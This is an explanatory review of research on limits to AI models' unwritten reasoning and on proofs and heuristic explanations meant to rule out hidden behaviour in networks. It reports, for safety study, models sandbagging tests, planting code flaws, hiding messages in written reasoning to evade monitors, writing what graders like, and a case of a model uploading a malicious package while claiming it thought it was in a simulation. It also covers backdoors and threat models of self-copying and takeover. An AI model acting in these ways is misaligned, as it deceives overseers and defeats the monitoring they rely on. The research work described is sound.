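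OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor through its written reasoning than the company's earlier models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, responded to concerns about its design by saying that the depth of the company's frontier models was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. They think greater depth plausibly contributed to Astra being harder to monitor, but the cause is unclear.

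### What models can solve without writing

Ryan Greenblatt, a co-author of the Redwood paper, has measured what models can do when they must answer immediately. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025), Claude Opus 4.5 correctly answered 45% of 907 fairly easy competition maths problems this way, compared with about 91% when it could write out its reasoning. Without writing, it correctly counted the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but it failed to count the three-digit palindromes that are multiples of 11 (there are eight).

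Adding meaningless text after the problem, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, raised the score to 51%. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect. Extra tokens barely change the maximum depth, but they let the model do more computation in parallel. A limit on depth therefore does not limit total hidden computation.

*Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)* (Greenblatt, 2025) estimates that Opus 4.5 could solve half of the problems that take a strong high-school student about 3.5 minutes, and that this time had been doubling every nine months. If that trend continued, it would have reached about nine minutes by late 2026. The student times are Opus 4.5's estimates, so the trend is more informative than the exact figures.

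A more direct test of dependent steps uses questions in which one fact leads to another. To name the element whose atomic number is the age at which Nikola Tesla died, a model has to recall that Tesla died at 86 and then that element 86 is radon. A three-step question asks for the flower of the US state that joined the union in the position given by Alexander Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports these results:

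| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model scored at or near chance. Gemini's scores are less certain than the others because Greenblatt could not turn off its written reasoning and had to use a workaround.

In *Think Fast* (2026), Gould, Ward and colleagues estimate the length of tasks that frontier models can complete without written reasoning. Sheffield and colleagues caution that there is no standard way to get a model's best performance in such tests. A model may not try hard when it has to answer at once, or may deliberately underperform. Training it for the test can solve this problem but may also teach it new skills.

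### Why the bound is so far above the results

Gemma 3 1B's bound is close to 2,000 circuit steps, yet much larger models struggle to link four facts. One reason is that a circuit step may be a single addition, while recalling a fact may take several layers of more than 70 steps each. The model also needs steps to read the question and choose its answer.

The bound also describes what a given design could do with the best possible weights, while a test measures only what training has produced. Greenblatt found some evidence that depth is not what stops models at four facts. When the prompt included tables of the relevant facts and repeated both the tables and the problem, Opus 4.5 followed two or three links perfectly and four links more than 75% of the time. It evidently had enough layers for four lookups, so its difficulty was probably in recalling the facts in a usable order.

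Tested ability has also grown much faster than depth. Over three years, a task length that doubles every nine months grows about 16-fold, while depth might not double. Models seem to be using their depth more effectively, so hidden reasoning could grow even if the bound stayed the same. The true limit for a current model is somewhere between what it has done in tests and what its circuit allows, and that range is very wide.

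### Goals and honest writing

Neither figure shows whether hidden steps serve a goal. The coding assistant that plants a flaw for one company needs to recognize the company and choose insecure code, which might take no more steps than answering the Tesla question. The hidden part can also be very short if it only selects a capability that the model already has.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the later course of models' reasoning from their hidden states. They found that the models mostly prepared the next few steps and had no precise plan for the whole answer. This result is from ordinary problem-solving, and a model with a reason to hide a plan might behave differently.

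A low depth also does not make the written reasoning honest. During a cybersecurity test in 2026, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. It repeatedly wrote that it believed it was in a simulation, but Anthropic found that it had clear evidence otherwise and that its actions were consistent with knowing it was on the real internet. The model would not have needed a long chain of hidden steps to keep that knowledge out of the text.

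A model could also hide reasoning in the text it writes, using undetectable messages like those an attacker could use to steal weights. Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect that training a model to evade monitors this way would eventually work. The opaque serial depth measure counts a token as readable even if it carries such a message, so the hidden chain of reasoning could be much longer than the bound.

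Paraphrasing a model's written reasoning at every step would remove many hidden messages. If the model still performed as well, it probably did not depend on them. Paraphrasing only occasionally would be less effective, because the model could reason in a code between paraphrases and then state the result in plain language. Even frequent paraphrasing could miss a model that used a code rarely, for a single important action.

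### Use in safety arguments

The safety case assumes that some harmful projects need a lot of sequential thought. Sheffield and colleagues' examples include secretly starting an unauthorized copy of a model inside a company and planning to disempower humanity. If a model cannot do this thinking silently, it has to write some of it down, where a monitor can look for it. The argument fails if the project needs less thought than expected, the model can disguise its writing, or the monitor misses the harmful reasoning in it.

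Anthropic's safety reports use arguments of this kind. The fourth claim in the February 2026 sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 is that the model has limited opaque reasoning and agentic capabilities. A broader risk report from the same month makes the same claim and considers whether deliberate underperformance could distort the evidence. The April 2026 *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview assesses opaque reasoning alongside the model's ability to keep secrets and to act carefully and decisively.

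METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, has reviewed some of these reports. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026), METR found the evidence on Opus 4.6 generally clear but thought more analysis would improve the report in places.

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* discusses how training had exposed the models' written reasoning to grading pressure. Such pressure can teach a model to write what graders like, which would make its written reasoning less useful to a monitor.

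In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August report. Its best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. This judgement covered capabilities in general, not just unwritten reasoning. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

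Examples Anthropic had withheld from the public also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Limits on unwritten reasoning offer little protection if written reasoning is poorly monitored.

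## Proofs and explanations that charge for what is unexplained

A limit on depth applies to every network of a given design, so it does not use what an analyst has learned about one network's weights. Compact proofs and surprise accounting do use that knowledge. In a compact proof, the analyst uses an explanation of a network to prove that the network performs well, and must assume the worst about every part the explanation leaves out. In surprise accounting, the analyst adds the bits needed to state the explanation to the bits needed to describe the behaviour it fails to predict.

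### Proving that a small network finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 tiny transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each transformer has one attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 parameters. On average, they answer 99.92% of the 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs correctly.

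The explanation is that the head gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies whatever it attends to. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference, and neither does the direct path, through which the last number reaches the output without passing through the head.

A proof combines a general argument with a calculation on one model's weights. The argument shows that the calculation's result can never exceed the model's true accuracy. Gross and colleagues measure the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

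The brute-force proof runs the model on every input. It gives the exact accuracy and needs no explanation of how the model works, but it quickly becomes impractical. With eight numbers instead of four, there would be 281 trillion inputs.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For example, the model must answer 50 on the input (50, 20, 7, 31) if it answers 50 on every sequence that ends in 31 and contains 50 and at most one other number from that input. The analyst therefore needs to check only sequences with up to three different numbers, so the work grows with the cube of the vocabulary size.

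Even shorter proofs avoid checking all these combinations by bounding parts of the model separately and assuming that the worst cases all happen together.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without the averaging trick | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Sub-cubic, with a simplified direct path and crude error limits | 2 million | 0.0003% |

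The averaging trick handles parts that depend on the same quantity. Suppose one part contributes −y and another y, where y is between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but an analyst who minimizes them separately gets a minimum of −10 + 0 = −10. Moving the average of the second part into the first before minimizing removes this error. The trick works only if the analyst knows which quantities affect which parts, and here that knowledge doubled the proved accuracy.

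Explanations that fitted the model better also tended to give tighter bounds. Some of the proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern in which larger numbers get more attention. Among proofs of the same length, bounds tended to be tighter for models whose tables were closer to that pattern.

Gross and colleagues also counted unexplained dimensions, the free numbers still needed to describe the model's behaviour if the explanation's claims about its structure are true. Brute force leaves about a billion, one for each pair of input and possible output. The cubic proof leaves about 16,000 and the shorter ones 4,000 to 8,000, which is still a lot for a model with 8,300 parameters.

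### What a proved accuracy rules out

In a proof, researchers have to assume that the unexplained part of a model takes the values that do the most damage, rather than setting it to its average values as in the circuit tests described earlier. The result also covers every possible input, including rare triggers that an average score would miss if they were absent from the test data.

The guarantee is still about how often the model is right. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows wrong answers on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, although the model actually gets closer to 13,000 wrong. Either number could easily include an error planted on one particular input.

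An analyst must also define correct behaviour mathematically before proving anything about it. This is easy for a model that finds the largest of four numbers, but much harder for a coding assistant that must not plant security flaws.

### How small errors add up

Gross and colleagues identify compounding errors as the main obstacle to short proofs. Two matrices are enough to show the problem:

A = (10, 0; 0, 1) and B = (10, 0; 0, 1).

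Suppose the analyst understands only the 10 in each matrix and treats the 1 as error. The explained product has one nonzero entry, 100. The true product is (100, 0; 0, 1), so the real error is 1.

If the analyst knows only that each error has a size of at most 1, the proof has to allow for errors that line up with the explained part. Each 10 could then be 11, and the product could be 121. The worst-case error is

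10 × 1 + 1 × 10 + 1 × 1 = 21,

which is 21 times the real one. With four such matrices, the worst case is 11⁴ − 10⁴ = 4,641, while the real error is still 1. With eight, the worst-case error is larger than the explained product itself, and the bound is useless.

The attention scores in the 151 transformers come from a product of four matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the proof guaranteed nothing. Multiplying the matrices first would show that the errors mostly don't build up, but a short proof is supposed to avoid that multiplication. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why errors don't build up.

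### Proofs for larger models

Later researchers used compact proofs to compare explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) turns competing accounts of the same small networks into proofs, and its own account gives tighter bounds with shorter proofs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) criticizes earlier work on modular addition networks for describing the MLP by listing its output for every input, which does not compress the computation at all.

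Writing a new proof by hand for each model is slow. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to build one from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that uses one set of features to reconstruct many layers at once. The limit on the error after layer ℓ is

ε(ℓ) = K(ℓ) × ε(ℓ−1) + new error at layer ℓ,

where K(ℓ) is the most that the layer can enlarge a difference in its input. If every layer could double a difference and added 0.1 of its own, the limit would be 1.5 after four layers and about 110 billion after 40.

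The researchers tried this on TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories. They obtained a meaningful bound within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. Part of the new error comes from features that act on the same neuron. The proof handles one dominant feature per neuron and counts the others as error, and on average the dominant feature supplied only 30% of the total. Training the crosscoder to avoid such overlaps raised this share to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%. Initial results suggest that measuring these interactions could help detect sleeper agents, which are models trained to misbehave when they see a trigger.

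Guarantees for larger models cover much less. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) certifies that an attention head keeps attending to the same token when the numbers representing the input change slightly. Earlier work had identified two heads in the first layer of GPT-2 that attend to repeated names and seemed to do the same job. When tested with a tiny change on 60 prompts containing a repeated name, one head passed on all 60 prompts and the other on only one.

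The largest model they tested, GPT-2 medium, has 355 million parameters. They certified 41% of cases on it, while a direct search found no counterexample in 91%. For layers after the first, the certificates rely partly on sampled error estimates with a safety margin. The certified regions are also very small. By Zhang and colleagues' calibration, the permitted change is 3 to 7% of what it would take to swap one token for its nearest neighbour, so a certified region contains no other text, and a trigger phrase would always be outside it.

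### Scoring an explanation in bits

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, funded the work of Gross and colleagues. Drawing on that work, ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal". A proof has to allow for every interaction between parts of a network that it can't rule out, and interactions are hard to rule out.

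ARC proposed heuristic explanations instead. A mathematician can estimate that 0 makes up one in ten of the digits of π by treating the digits as random, without proving that they behave this way. A heuristic explanation similarly treats the parts of a network as unrelated unless someone has pointed out a connection. ARC's estimates for the transformers that find the largest number were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were.

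A new discovery can overturn the conclusion of a heuristic explanation. If the analyst has missed a connection, the estimate can be wrong, whereas a proof's bound would be looser but still true.

Surprise accounting measures the quality of such an explanation:

total surprise = bits to state the explanation + bits of behaviour still unexplained.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. Its two halves read the same inputs, and a final gate combines their outputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs.

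| Explanation so far | Bits to state it | Bits unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Every AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three times in four, so noticing that the final gate is an OR leaves 256 × log₂(1/0.75) = 106.25 bits of surprise. The pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits to state and raises the chance of TRUE only to 78%. Noticing that the AND and OR gates are swapped takes another 7 bits and completes the explanation, because it shows that one half of the circuit is the opposite of the other, and "X or not X" is always true.

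These numbers depend on what the analyst considers a random circuit. If each gate could have been any of four kinds instead of two, specifying that the final gate is an OR would take 2 bits.

### What a residual of k bits would exclude

In the third row of the table, 91 bits of behaviour are unexplained, but the undiscovered structure takes only 7 bits to describe. The size of the unexplained behaviour is therefore a poor estimate of the size of the mechanism that produces it.

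It does set a kind of upper limit. If k bits remain unexplained, explaining them completely would save k bits, so no further pattern that takes more than k bits to state can lower the total. An analyst who only wants a better score can therefore stop looking for patterns longer than k bits.

That aim can leave out dangerous mechanisms. Suppose a coding assistant has written a million programs and planted a flaw in one of them. An explanation that allows for flaws at this rate leaves about 21 bits unexplained, most of which specify which program has the flaw. The hidden link between a company and insecure code in the earlier example took about 40 bits to state. Adding it would raise the total, so by this measure it is better to leave the link out and treat the flaw as an accident. With two flaws, about 41 bits are unexplained without the link, so adding it lowers the total only slightly.

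Even a residual of zero, like an average score, describes only behaviour on the sampled inputs. For ARC's circuit, the sample included every possible input, so the final explanation is also a proof.

A small total residual is also unrealistic for a language model. Even 0.01 bits per token left unexplained over a billion tokens would add up to 10 million bits, enough to hide hundreds of thousands of such flaws.

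ARC also tests whether an explanation is complete by comparing its total surprise with the amount of selection that produced the behaviour. The circuit's designer built one half at random and derived the other from it, which fixed 23 choices, and the best explanation takes 23 bits. A higher total would have suggested that there was more to find. Like Browne's conservation law, this test checks an explanation against a figure that does not depend on it. For a trained network, though, the only easy limit on the amount of selection is the size of the weights, which is 144 billion bits for a model with 9 billion 16-bit parameters.

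### Networks with fewer than 1,500 parameters

ARC's *AlgZoo*, released in January 2026, is a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters for testing whether researchers can explain a model fully. ARC has done the most work on the networks that process a sequence of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second largest.

The smallest of these has 10 parameters and reads two numbers. It makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Its answer depends on the sign of a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where x₀ and x₁ are the inputs and the coefficients a₀ and a₁ take different values in six regions. ARC's explanation consists of these checks:

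| Check | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 parameters, and whether 4 of them are larger than 1 in size | 14 |
| Which coefficient is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| Coefficients equal to within 1 part in 2,048 in each of the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

The checks predict the error rate almost exactly, so close to 0 bits remain unexplained. ARC thinks producing this network plausibly required about 40 bits' worth of choices during training, and considers the network fully understood.

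Checking regions one by one is impractical for deep networks because the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the work for a network with 32 parameters, which it believes it has more or less fully explained.

The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC worked out what 5 of the 16 neurons do. One keeps track of the largest number before the latest one. Most of the other 11 have too many connections to separate in this way. ARC used the same idea to design a network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but most of the trained network's neurons have no known counterpart in it.

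At 3.6 bits per parameter, 432 parameters could store about 1,600 bits, or 40 links of the kind in the coding example. Large language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so ARC considers explaining these networks practically a prerequisite for fully explaining language models.

### Predicting behaviour without running the model

ARC now mostly uses a more practical test than surprise accounting. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs would, given the same computing budget. The estimate may use advice about the network's structure, as long as the advice isn't much longer than the weights.

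Such explanations are attractive mainly because they can help estimate the probability of rare behaviour. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ runs to observe one catastrophe. An analyst who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million runs and multiply the estimates.

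The estimate depends entirely on the claim that the conditions are independent. If a hidden process made them occur together, the true probability could be one in a million, which is a trillion times the estimate. ARC's researchers accept that an estimate can fail this way, but they believe that whenever one does, the network contains some structure that explains the failure and that the advice could describe.

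ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (May 2026) describes a method that tracks how the averages and correlations of activations change from layer to layer in random networks. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it sometimes matched the accuracy of random sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It could also estimate, with an error of under 30%, some probabilities 100 times too small for sampling to detect. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports methods that compete with sampling on related problems, including how often a random logical formula is true.

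*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), the source of the result on networks, conjectures that this kind of analysis can match any estimation method if the analyst also knows how training produced the weights. If that is right, someone could predict how often one chess program beats another without having them play.

So far the method works only for wide networks with random weights, and it breaks down as the networks get deeper. ARC has launched a public contest, with at least $100,000 in prizes, to improve on it for networks with eight hidden layers. Training creates the kind of unusual correlations that the method ignores, and any hidden cognition would also come from training.

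### Worst-case and average-case guarantees

Compact proofs make worst-case assumptions about the unexplained part of one particular model. ARC instead aims for estimates that are accurate on average over the random choices made in training. This guarantee is easier to achieve, and it still limits how often large errors occur. If the squared error averages ε², at most one model in a million can be off by more than 1,000ε.

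A developer who trains one model from an ordinary random start could rely on this guarantee, but it would not apply if someone had trained a million models and kept the most deceptive one. ARC says the advice should record any such selection. The estimator would have to use this record without verifying it, because verification would multiply the computing time by roughly the number of parameters.

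Cryptographic results show that, under standard assumptions, a builder can plant behaviour in a network that no efficient inspection of the finished weights will find. No general method can therefore certify every possible network as free of hidden behaviour, however good interpretability becomes.

The usual reply is that adversaries don't build trained networks. Gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps, selects for good performance and doesn't evidently favor networks whose workings are disguised. This reply is reasonable for a developer who controlled the data and the training, but weaker for someone who downloads a model from a stranger or whose training data an attacker has altered. Ordinary training can also produce networks that are hard to explain, such as the 432-parameter network, in which nobody tried to hide anything.

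ARC also plans to watch training and record each new structure as it forms, so that the advice includes whatever the model has learned. This would avoid recovering everything from the finished weights, but it requires access to the whole training run, which outside auditors rarely have. It also requires a way to recognize structure and write it down. According to an overview by one of ARC's researchers, ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of that step, and continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".
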